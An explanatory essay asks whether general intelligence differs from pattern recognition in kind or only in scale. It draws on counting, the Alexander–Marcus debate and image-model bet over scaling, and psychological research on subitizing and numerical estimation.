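# Does general intelligence differ from pattern recognition in kind or only in scale? The evidence from counting

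## What the question means and why counting is a test of it

Researchers in cognitive science, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence ask whether general intelligence differs from pattern recognition in kind or only in scale. Pattern recognition means responding to an input based on its similarity to earlier inputs, without following an explicit rule step by step. A person does this when spotting a friend's face, and so does software that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. General intelligence means the ability to solve new problems across many domains, including problems unlike earlier ones. Some researchers expect a pattern-recognition system to become generally intelligent as it grows, while others expect it to still lack something that people have, even as it masters more tasks.

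Two systems differ only in scale if giving the weaker one more of the same resources (neurons in an animal, or parameters, data and memory in a machine) would close the gap. They differ in kind if the weaker one lacks a mechanism or representation that more of those resources would not supply. The distinction is not always sharp. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which applies it to human and animal minds, adds that a gradual gain in one ability can produce a difference in kind in another.

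### Three questions under one name

People who argue about kind and scale are often asking different questions. They may be asking whether two systems use the same mechanism, whether one can handle a range of problems that the other cannot, or whether growth alone would bring one to the level of the other. An eight-digit calculator and a twelve-digit calculator share a mechanism but differ in range. A child who has memorised the products up to twelve times twelve covers the same range as a child who works each one out, but by a different mechanism.

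A standard philosophical example of the second situation is Blockhead, a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, 2024) describes it. A huge team has written, in advance, a good reply to anything a judge might ask the machine. It only looks up these replies, but its conversation would pass for a person's. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the processing inside a system as well as on its behaviour. If he is right, a test score cannot settle the mechanism question.

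Recent papers that seem opposed are partly addressing different questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) addresses mechanism, arguing that people and language models both handle everyday questions of cause and effect by matching patterns, because such problems are too open-ended for an abstract model to be useful. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) starts from failures of range, such as models that learn "A is B" and then cannot supply "B is A", and infers that apparent reasoning may be retrieval. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) takes a middle position on growth, arguing that large stores of patterns are the base of human intelligence too, but that something must be added to select and regulate them.

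Counting is a useful test partly because *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* concedes that an abstract model helps when a problem is well defined, and few problems are better defined than finding how many items there are. Counting also joins two abilities, since people can tell the number of items at a glance up to about four, which psychologists call subitizing, and beyond that can apply a rule that has no upper limit. Dai and Fan (2026) chose counting in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* because it needs almost no knowledge. In a row of identical items, each item adds one to the total, and the total cannot be read from any single item.

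Counting is still a narrow skill. A doorman's clicker applies the rule perfectly and has no general intelligence, so success at counting proves little. Failure is more informative, because a system that cannot go beyond its examples even in counting lacks something it would need for new problems.

### The table and the rule

Suppose two devices report how many strokes are in a row. One has a table of twenty pictures, showing rows of one to twenty strokes. It finds the picture that matches the row and reports the number beside it. The other device starts at zero and adds one for each stroke as it moves along the row. For rows of up to twenty strokes, nobody could tell the devices apart by their answers.

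For twenty-one strokes, the rule gives 21. The table has no entry, so the device that uses it gives nothing, or 20 if its builder has set it to return the closest match. With that setting, it would also give 20 for thirty strokes or three hundred.

Enlarging the table from 20 entries to 1,000 makes its range fifty times larger, so the two devices first give different results at 1,001 instead of 21. The device with the table still looks up each answer. Someone who can already count also has to supply the 980 new answers.

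Any number missing from a table can be included in a bigger one, but no table can contain every number. Both statements are true, and much of the argument over scale consists of one side asserting the first while the other asserts the second. The second may not matter much in practice if nobody will ever need to count past 1,000.

The row of strokes is also the easiest case for a table. If the items can lie anywhere on a five-by-five grid, the table needs an entry for each of 2²⁵ possible pictures, more than 33 million, although the answers run only from 0 to 25. The rule works unchanged. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same problem in the language models of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. A wider window captures longer connections between words, but the data needed grow exponentially with the size of the window.

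Real pattern recognisers do better than a bare lookup table because they apply what held for one input to similar ones. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define exactly how far this can go for inputs of a fixed length. They treat two fragments of an input as equivalent if the training data show them in at least *k* shared contexts and swapping one for the other never changes the output. A learner can then get from an input it has seen to one it has not by swapping equivalent fragments one after another. The inputs it can reach this way make up the "coverage" of the data, and pattern matching offers no basis for an answer outside it.

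They tested this on small networks with an invented task. Two symbols determine a hidden value, which combines with a third symbol to determine the answer. Both steps used random lookup tables, so the network could not rely on arithmetic patterns. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, the network learned new combinations sooner and better when more shared contexts supported the swap. On combinations outside the coverage, it stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long it trained. Increasing the network's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change how fast the amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols.

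That is good evidence about one way networks reach an answer, but it does not show that they have no other way. When the tables are random, no learner can infer an entry it has not been shown. Counting is different because adding one is the same operation at 21 as at 20. Chang and colleagues list generalization from a shared operator as a separate mechanism. A row longer than any in the training data falls outside their definition, so a system that counts it correctly, and not by luck, must be using something besides the swaps.

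### One short rule for every set

The adding device relies on the successor function, the rule that after every whole number *n* comes *n* + 1. It also relies on recursion, which means defining or computing something by applying the same rule to its own result. Two lines are enough to define a count:

- The count of an empty set is 0.
- The count of a set with one more item in it is the count of the old set, plus 1.

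For three strokes this gives ((0 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 3. The same two lines determine the answer for three million strokes without anyone having to store it beforehand. Addition is defined from the successor function in the same way: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* + (*n* + 1) is (*a* + *n*) + 1.

No physical counter can count forever. A person saying one number a second without sleep would need almost 32 years to reach a billion. A car odometer with six number wheels counts miles up to 999,999 and then returns to zero. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts the mathematician Alan Turing's idealized machine, which has an endless paper tape for memory, with a personal computer, which can imitate such machines only until its memory runs out.

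If every real counter stops somewhere, then for each one some finite table gives all the same answers, so we need a reason to credit any counter with a rule rather than a table.

The usual reply distinguishes competence (the rule a system has) from performance (what it manages with limited memory, time and attention). The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for grammar. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it against the view that the mind is fundamentally a network of associations. They argued that assuming an unlimited competence at least rules out "inappropriate tricks (such as storing all the pairs that define a function)", which is how the counting table works. As evidence, they noted that people often do better with more time, stronger motivation or a pencil and paper, even though none of these teaches them anything new about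 language or arithmetic.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who built network models, doubted that a mind with a truly recursive grammar would fail after so few embedded clauses as in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other recursive sentences are easy, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, so the difficulty must come from memory, not recursion. They granted that no argument from first principles settles whether to set memory limits aside when describing grammar, and they rested their main case on other grounds.

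The caution is deserved, because the distinction can excuse any failure. A defender of the twenty-entry table could claim that the table has the full rule and merely runs short of memory. The kind of help each device can use shows why this claim is wrong. An odometer given a seventh wheel, identical to the other six and linked in the same way, counts ten times as far, even though the new wheel contains no answers. Blank paper doesn't help the table, which needs new entries with the numbers already filled in. So if a system has competence beyond its present performance, it should do better when it gets more room or time but no new answers.

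### Networks, size and added procedure

An artificial neural network is a collection of connected units. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The network's adjustable numbers, which are mostly weights, are called parameters, and researchers usually give a network's size as its number of parameters. A language model is a network trained on text to predict what comes next. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes this as pattern completion, in which the model is given a text that follows some pattern and supplies a likely continuation. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out and then uses as input.

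The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neural network can carry out the step-by-step operations of a conventional computer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed. A network is therefore not a pattern recogniser by definition. Whether a given network is one depends on which procedure its training has produced.

A bigger table is still a table, but a bigger network might learn to do something different, so the growth question is open for networks. Shanahan thought it plausible that enough parameters and suitable data could yield a completion mechanism with some generality. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that adding units to a network changes its computational structure, whereas adding tape to a Turing machine leaves its program unchanged. But if growth changes a network's structure, it may also introduce a new mechanism.

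Growth in this sense means more parameters, data or memory with the same procedure. Developers also improve their systems by having a model write out its steps, connecting it to a calculator or a program, or changing how they train it. They often make several of these changes in the same release that makes the model larger, so an improvement from one release to the next is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

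Counting letters shows why it matters whether the difference is one of kind or of scale. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter, so "DEEPSEEK" may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, written-out reasoning overcomes this obstacle. The gain comes from the added steps, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

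A chain of thought resembles pencil and paper, but it has limits. Chang and colleagues found that training on worked steps reduced the data their networks needed, although the networks still failed when one symbol affected the answer by two paths. Dai and Fan found that reasoning typically didn't help with long rows of identical items. Their explanation is that a note such as "37 so far" helps only if the model can find the thirty-seventh item again, and nothing distinguishes that item from the others. When a model writes a short program that counts correctly, the program applies the rule, and the model deserves credit for calling on the program.

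### What to ask of a counter

Researchers can ask the same questions about a child, a crow or a neural network, including how it handles numbers within its range. Correct answers alone don't show whether it uses a memorized table or a rule, but timing and errors may. If each additional item adds to the time taken, it is probably working step by step. Psychologists disagree even about adults who answer 3 + 4 at once. Some think these adults recall a stored fact, while others think they count very quickly.

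Just beyond the range, the system may give no answer, repeat the largest answer it has, give estimates that become less precise as the numbers grow, or keep counting correctly with an occasional slip. Being off by one in a long count is a mistake that a tired person following a rule would make. If the system answers 20 for every large set, that suggests it is relying on stored answers.

The counting range might be extended by more examples with their answers, a larger brain or network, more time, a list of number words, a sheet of paper or written-out steps. Only an extension that comes from increasing size, with everything else held fixed, is direct evidence that growth alone is enough.

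## The dispute between Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus over larger models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, have argued publicly since 2022 about whether making a model larger can turn pattern recognition into understanding. The argument goes back to tests that Marcus ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and published in the online magazine The Gradient as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020).

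Marcus typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 continue it. Some continuations were sensible, such as one in which a speaker who grew up in Athens speaks fluent Greek. But when a passage described two trophies on a table and then the addition of another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave a total of 24. Facebook's chief AI scientist attributed such errors to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on, so Marcus also tried passages that needed no arithmetic. GPT-2 made mistakes about where things were as well. Given "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", it gave the conclusion that A is bigger than B.

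Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on the old question of how much of the mind is innate. Empiricists, following John Locke, hold that a mind gets nearly everything from experience, while nativists such as Noam Chomsky hold that it starts with a good deal built in. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million websites, but it had no built-in notion of a noun, an object or a number. Marcus thought that if it still could not add one trophy to two after that much experience, it was time to consider other approaches.

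Marcus argued that someone who reads the trophy sentence keeps track of what is on the table and gets the number from that. GPT-2 correctly predicted that a number should come next, but did not work out which number the story required. In 2022 Marcus described what was missing as "cognitive models of the world".

### Reruns on a larger model

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander typed Marcus's passages into an advanced version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. To check whether OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, he also tried a similar passage of his own for each one, and he found no sign that it had. Of nine passages that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It now gave three trophies and four cookies. Alexander also tried six of the original GPT-3's failures from an article Marcus had co-written, and he gave the later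 version four and a half out of six. He gave half a point for the passage about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because the model's output described this as odd dress for a courtroom.

To Alexander, this looked like a cycle. A critic shows that a model fails at an easy task and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. Then a bigger model does the task, and the critic finds another one that it can't do. Alexander admitted that this cycle doesn't prove Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly matched keywords, would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could fix that flaw, and the next one, without making ELIZA intelligent.

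We can learn little from one corrected answer to the trophy question. Even a small table of sums would include two plus one, so a model could answer correctly by looking up the sum or by applying a rule. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from size. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but Alexander was using a later version, and by 2022 OpenAI was also training its models on people's ratings of their answers.

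Alexander made a more general case for larger models in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He imagined that GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might give a person, and that GPT-3 could solve 40%. He argued that Marcus could not name a kind of problem that no later GPT would ever solve, and asked why the series should then stop short of 100%.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay that collects the sceptics' case, makes a good case that steady improvement is not sufficient for general intelligence. A program that stores all its training text in a lookup table also gets better at predicting the next word as it gets more text, and with enough text it would get as good as anyone liked. Nobody expects general intelligence from it, because it would need an absurd amount of text, so the speed of improvement matters too. Some methods also stop improving.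 Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions, can correctly label 45% of a standard set of small photographs, and nobody can get them to 99%. A reader objected below the essay that several of its other arguments, such as the one about networks forgetting what they learned, would equally show that people are not generally intelligent. That seems right, but it does not refute the lookup table argument.

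### Shallow and deep patterns

Alexander thinks a mind is pattern matching at every level. In his account, a network or a brain begins with simple patterns, such as the edges of objects, and builds layers of abstraction on them until some layers behave like formal logic. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he wrote that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that we call the result "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as those that humans can match.

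To support this, Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child and a short list of questions can't support much, and similar scores can come from different mechanisms, as Block's imaginary machine shows. But Alexander was arguing only that bad answers to questions like these cannot by themselves show that a mechanism is absent, since a five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that adults have and does what they do, only worse. This is a sound objection to the way Marcus argued from GPT-2's failures, but it does not show that GPT-3 is on the same path of development as the child.

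The word "pattern" is also ambiguous. "Add one for each item" is in some sense a pattern, and a very deep one. If Alexander means to include it, then a system that has learned to count by a rule is still a pattern matcher, and hardly any evidence could count against his view. If pattern recognition means responding to likeness without carrying out a rule, his view is easier to refute and more interesting. It then predicts that enough likeness-matching will either produce the same results as a rule or turn into one. Alexander put the odds that scaling works this way at close to 50-50.

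Alexander's and Marcus's forecasts were closer than their essays suggest, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 with no further paradigm shift, apart from necessities such as sensors and a longer input. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus took that to mean a 60% chance of a shift, and put his own estimate at 90%. He also gave an 80% chance that AI would need symbol manipulation, in which a system stores and combines explicit propositions as a conventional program does. Alexander's figures implied a 34% chance. So although Alexander defended scaling, in 2022 he too thought that something besides size would probably have to change.

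Marcus also said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was only a bigger GPT-3 could watch a whole film, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell us when to laugh. Requiring the model to be "only bigger" isolates the effect of size, but it also makes the test unlikely to take place, since a developer with the money for such a model has every reason to improve other things at the same time.

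### The image bet

DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from written descriptions, came out in 2022. It was bad at compositionality, which is roughly the ability to understand or build a whole out of its parts. Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, and got pictures with the right general feel and the wrong arrangement. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that solving them was as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100 on five scenes:

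- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

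On 1 June 2025, the best image model they could access would make ten pictures of each of five scenes. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Robots could replace people in the scenes because some models at the time refused to draw humans. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Marked by |
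|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's team at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In 2022 the models drew most of the requested objects but combined them in whatever way was most plausible, so the lipstick went on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander declared victory that September, counting three of Imagen's scenes as correct. His readers protested, and Chen's team accepted only the scene with the cat. By June 2025 there was little left to dispute. The basketball, which was meant to be red, looked orange, but Gwern attributed that to the yellow tint of the whole picture.

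The terms were lenient. A model that gets each scene right in only one picture out of ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries for that scene, and so about a 77% chance of getting three or more of the five scenes and winning the bet. According to Alexander, GPT-4o did much better and got all five scenes right on the first try. But five is a small sample, and a model that succeeds 55% of the time would get five in a row about once in twenty attempts.

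### Old prompts and new ones

Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but he objected to the larger claim that image models had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data, and that a developer can always create extra examples to deal with a known problem.

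Marcus then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen similar failures in under an hour. He predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

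Marcus concluded that the system does well on prompts people have already discussed and worse on others. His own examples don't quite support that. The stage scene is new, but also harder than anything in the bet, because it requires bodies with the wrong number of parts. When he tried a new prompt about as hard as those in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, GPT-4o drew it correctly. So the results depend less on novelty than he suggested and more on what the system has to draw.

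Pictures from 2026 fit that reading. Willison (2026), who has long tested models by asking for a pelican on a bicycle, posted a scene from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which an astronaut rides the cycling pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. In 2022, Marcus had cited the horse riding an astronaut as an image that models failed to draw. But Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked the same model for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. When he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs and a piece of a sixth. Google's Gemini left all eight legs in place.

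Image models also mislabel diagrams. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus found an attractive diagram of a bicycle on which the label for the rear brake pointed to a gear. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reported that GPT-4o could now label the part of a ladder that people stand on, after three failures the previous November. But more than a year later, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) still reported diagrams with absurd labels.

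These are informal trials by a few people, and people who post failures go looking for them, but the results are consistent. Models have become good at arranging whole objects, which is what the bet tested, and remain unreliable when an object must differ from its usual form in an exact way. Nearly every spider in a model's training data has eight legs. If a developer added thousands of seven-legged ones, the model would probably learn to draw them, but that is the same repair as adding a line to the table of strokes. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that scaling cannot close the gap, partly because training data almost never state what is absent from a picture, and partly because the networks' continuous arithmetic doesn't suit the all-or-nothing demands of logic. Developers can change the training data, so only the point about arithmetic, if it holds,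 would make this a difference of kind. Networks can imitate a conventional computer, which counts against the strongest version of that point.

In 2025 Marcus added that, as he understood it, models still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles by François Chollet and colleagues. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a better test than five published prompts, because each puzzle has its own rule. But Marcus was describing the models of mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times, so his remark isn't evidence of what today's models can do.

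A high score from a newer model would not show whether size was responsible either, since newer models rarely differ from older ones in size alone. The closest thing to a test of size in the 2022 debate was BIG-bench, a study with 442 authors that tested language models on many tasks. It, too, covered only the models of 2022. Performance rose with scale on some tasks but not others, and Marcus quoted the authors' view that progress would need new approaches "rather than scale alone".

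### Prompts of any length

Alexander himself raised the hardest objection to his view. After GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes, he asked it for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder. The raven was to hold a key, and the fox was to read a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The result didn't quite match the prompt. He wrote that a smart person can follow an arbitrarily complicated prompt. Perhaps models will become good enough for every reasonable task but never be unlimited in the way people are.

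Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a model gets each detail of a picture right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will draw ten details without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred details only 37% of the time. Its chance of making no mistakes falls below one half at 69 details. If a better model gets each detail right 99.9% of the time, that point moves to 693 details. Any improvement short of perfect accuracy raises this limit without removing it.

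If the 99% model can find the wrong details in its picture and redraw only those, one round of corrections leaves each detail wrong one time in 10,000, and the model gets all of a hundred details right 99% of the time. After a second round it could do the same with ten thousand. The improvement comes from repeating a procedure, not from greater accuracy on each attempt, so more time lets the model handle more details, as an extra wheel lets an odometer count higher.

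Alexander answers the objection by comparing the model to a person who hears a long prompt once and tries to keep it in mind, which people can do only up to a point. He compares this to mental arithmetic, where he thinks models break down at about the point where people do, managing two-digit multiplication but failing at three digits. He admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison with a listener is awkward because the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

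If the words of the prompt are available throughout, the model can't have forgotten them. A closer human comparison might be someone who has to paint the whole scene in one go, without stopping to check it against the instructions. In that case, Alexander could still be right that the limit is one of performance. People have limits too, and no painter would live long enough to work through a prompt with a billion details. But a painter can work through a list by ticking off each item, and that method doesn't change as the list grows.

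A model has the same thing only if it can check and repair its own work, and the early evidence that models could do this was poor. Marcus found that GPT-4o misread its own pictures when he asked it to diagnose the errors. Keleher reports that Gemini noticed that its spider was wrong but produced eight legs anyway, while ChatGPT's repair damaged legs that had been fine. The arithmetic above holds only if the model spots most of its mistakes and repairs them without changing the rest of the picture, and a model that can do neither gains nothing from extra rounds.

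Alexander expects the problem to go away once models can plan, drawing part of a picture, going back to the prompt and then drawing the rest. He says the necessary skills, such as self-reference and planning, might emerge from scaling and training or might have to be added by hand. Which of these happens made no difference to his bet with Vitor, but the question of kind or scale depends on it. If engineers have to add the checking loop, the larger model without it was missing a mechanism, and Marcus was right about that much. Alexander was right if the loop appears in a model that has only been made larger. His working-memory answer is compatible with either outcome.

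### What pattern matching can recover

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, give reasons to think pattern matching is more powerful than Marcus's side of the argument tends to assume. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with random invented words, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". Then they asked language models to translate the result into ordinary English. In one unpublished story, "He dragged a second chair" had become "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the surrounding nonsense as context, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

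One test used a sports story on the day it appeared, so the models cannot have looked it up. The story was about the trade of the American football player Jonnu Smith from the Dolphins to the Steelers. From the grammar and the few figures left in the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that it was reading about football, a player's record and a one-year contract. It also named the wrong teams, and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". Those mistakes are reasonable, since nothing left in the text ruled them out, but they show that the model fills a gap with whatever is most likely. Understanding a sentence often requires this, but it is not enough for counting a long row of strokes, where the most likely total can easily be off by one. The published examples are illustrations, and a full account of the results is still to come.

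Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think that people mostly reason in the same way. Adults who can correctly define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one, presumably because two of its three digits are odd. Anyone applying the rule should never make this mistake. A calculator doesn't make it, because its procedure doesn't depend on what the digits look like.

They answer that people do mathematics by extending a pattern-matching mind with tools, including numerals, notation, diagrams and language. This helps Alexander with his hardest problem, because the person who can follow a prompt of any length is really a person with a written list. But it also complicates his argument. If people became able to count without limit by acquiring a numeral system, the difference came from an added tool rather than a larger brain, although pattern-matching minds were able to invent that tool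 and can learn to use it.

### Whether there is one thing to scale

So far both men have assumed that general intelligence exists and that a larger model either approaches it or doesn't. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that it exists in an essay that Aaronson published in June 2022. He first separated the scientific question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of how to build better machines. He thought the evidence suggested that people don't think that way. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get fairly good at language in three years. A later model might avoid every blunder Marcus could think of and still not work as a person does, much as an aeroplane flies without working as a bird does.

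Pinker thought the engineering question of whether scaling leads to general intelligence was badly posed, because "general intelligence" doesn't name a mechanism. Similarly, horsepower is a meaningful measurement of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. In his view, intelligence is using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

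Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead: a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours, and Aaronson thought it would surely deserve to be called superintelligent. Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, and that a thousandfold increase in speed makes almost no difference when searching an exponentially large space of theories. Aaronson has the better argument, because his imaginary program has Einstein's talent for finding the promising part of that space as well as the extra speed. But for the same reason, the example can't help Alexander. It shows what more resources would do for a mind that already has the right mechanisms, whereas a table of twenty pictures would still have no entry for twenty-one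 strokes if it ran a thousand times faster.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on a view close to Pinker's to argue against ranking minds on a single scale. They too define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite being succeeds at everything, and there is no neutral way to weight each success. People, for example, have very limited working memory and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We should expect machines built on different principles to have strange profiles, excelling at some tasks and failing badly at others that seem trivial to us.

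On this view, a bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as an optical illusion doesn't prove that people lack it, and success on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability. This weakens both Alexander's five pictures and Marcus's five-legged dog as evidence. It weakens Marcus's wider complaint less, because he has been collecting failures involving parts and wholes for years, and similar failures that persist from model to model may well have a common cause.

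It also raises a problem for Alexander's statement that AI systems still differ greatly in degree from people. If there is no single line, a difference in degree has no clear meaning for intelligence as a whole, though it does for a particular ability. Researchers can find how long a row must be before a system miscounts, and test whether more parameters, more examples or a sheet of paper changes that length, without having to decide how intelligent the system is.

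## How people see small numbers without counting

Psychologists usually measure subitizing, the ability to tell the number of up to about four items at a glance, by showing people scattered dots and asking them to say how many there are as quickly as possible. For one to four dots, people answer fast and almost without error, and each extra dot adds only 40 to 100 milliseconds. Beyond four, each extra dot adds roughly 250 to 350 milliseconds, so people take one and a half to two seconds longer to answer for ten dots than for four.

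Researchers noticed in the 1870s that people can see small numbers without counting, according to Pelland's *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention* (2024). E. L. Kaufman and colleagues coined the word "subitizing" in 1949, from the Latin for "sudden", and applied it to numbers up to six. Later studies have put the limit between three and seven. *Spatial and chromatic properties of numerosity estimation in isolation and context* traces part of this disagreement to differences in the displays people saw and the curves researchers fitted to the results. The limit also varies from person to person, so four is a convenient approximation.

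The jump in answering times obviously happens because people start to count. It is harder to explain why they don't need to count smaller numbers of things.

### Estimates and their errors

People who see dots too briefly to count can still say roughly how many there were. Psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system, a capacity shared with many animals to estimate numerosity (the perceived number of items in a set). The error in these estimates grows with the number, and over a wide range it grows in proportion. This is called Weber's law. The Weber fraction is the spread of a person's estimates divided by the number estimated. If it is 0.15, estimates of 20 dots typically miss by about 3, and those of 100 dots by about 15.

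When people compare the sizes of two sets, the ratio matters more than the difference. Telling 10 from 20 is about as hard as telling 100 from 200. *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities* gives 1:2 as the closest ratio that infants can tell apart and 7:8 as the closest for adults. Adults who have no words for exact numbers can also estimate quantities, as can some artificial networks that learn from pictures.

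In 1994, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen suggested that subitizing might just be estimation with an error too small to notice. On this view, a person could trust the estimate for small sets and start counting when it became unreliable. This would produce the break in answering times even if people had only one way of seeing number.

To check this idea with arithmetic, suppose a person's estimates of *n* dots follow a bell curve centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of 0.15*n*, and the person rounds each estimate to the nearest whole number. The answer is right when the estimate is within half a dot of *n*.

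| Dots shown | Correct with a Weber fraction of 0.15 | Correct with a Weber fraction of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% |
| 8 | 32% | 79% |
| 20 | 13% | 38% |

No single Weber fraction fits both people's accuracy with four dots and their errors with twenty. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would get three dots wrong about a quarter of the time, which is more often than people do. To be right about four dots 99% of the time, a person would need a fraction of about 0.05. That person would also name eight dots correctly at a glance about four times in five, and would estimate a hundred dots to within about five. People are much worse than that with large sets.

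### Eight dots and eighty

In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, Revkin, Piazza and colleagues (2008) tested whether Weber's law fully explains how people see small numbers without counting. Eighteen adults named the number of dots in two tasks, one with one to eight dots and the other with multiples of ten from 10 to 80. Participants knew that the second task used only multiples of ten. They saw worked examples before each block and got feedback after every trial. A flickering pattern replaced the dots, and participants had to answer within a second, which left no time to count. Telling 20 from 30 involves the same ratio as telling 2 from 3, so if Weber's law were the whole explanation, people should have named 10, 20, 30 and 40 as accurately as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

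Participants made almost no errors from one to four, but their error rate rose steeply from five. In the other task, which used multiples of ten, they often made mistakes even at 20 and 30. Overall, they got 21% of the small numbers wrong and 51% of the multiples of ten. In a separate task, they picked the larger of two sets and had an average Weber fraction of 0.18. By the arithmetic above, someone with that fraction would name four dots correctly only about half the time.

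People have far more practice at naming three things than thirty, and a few hundred training trials may not make up for a lifetime. Revkin and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain the break between four and five, since both numbers are familiar. That is a fair reply, but people do name four things more often than five, and how often people come across each number matters a good deal.

They also found that people who were better at comparing large sets did not have a larger subitizing range (the correlation was −0.03). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from 17 people whose ranges were nearly all the same. With so few people, even a true correlation of 0.4 is still possible.

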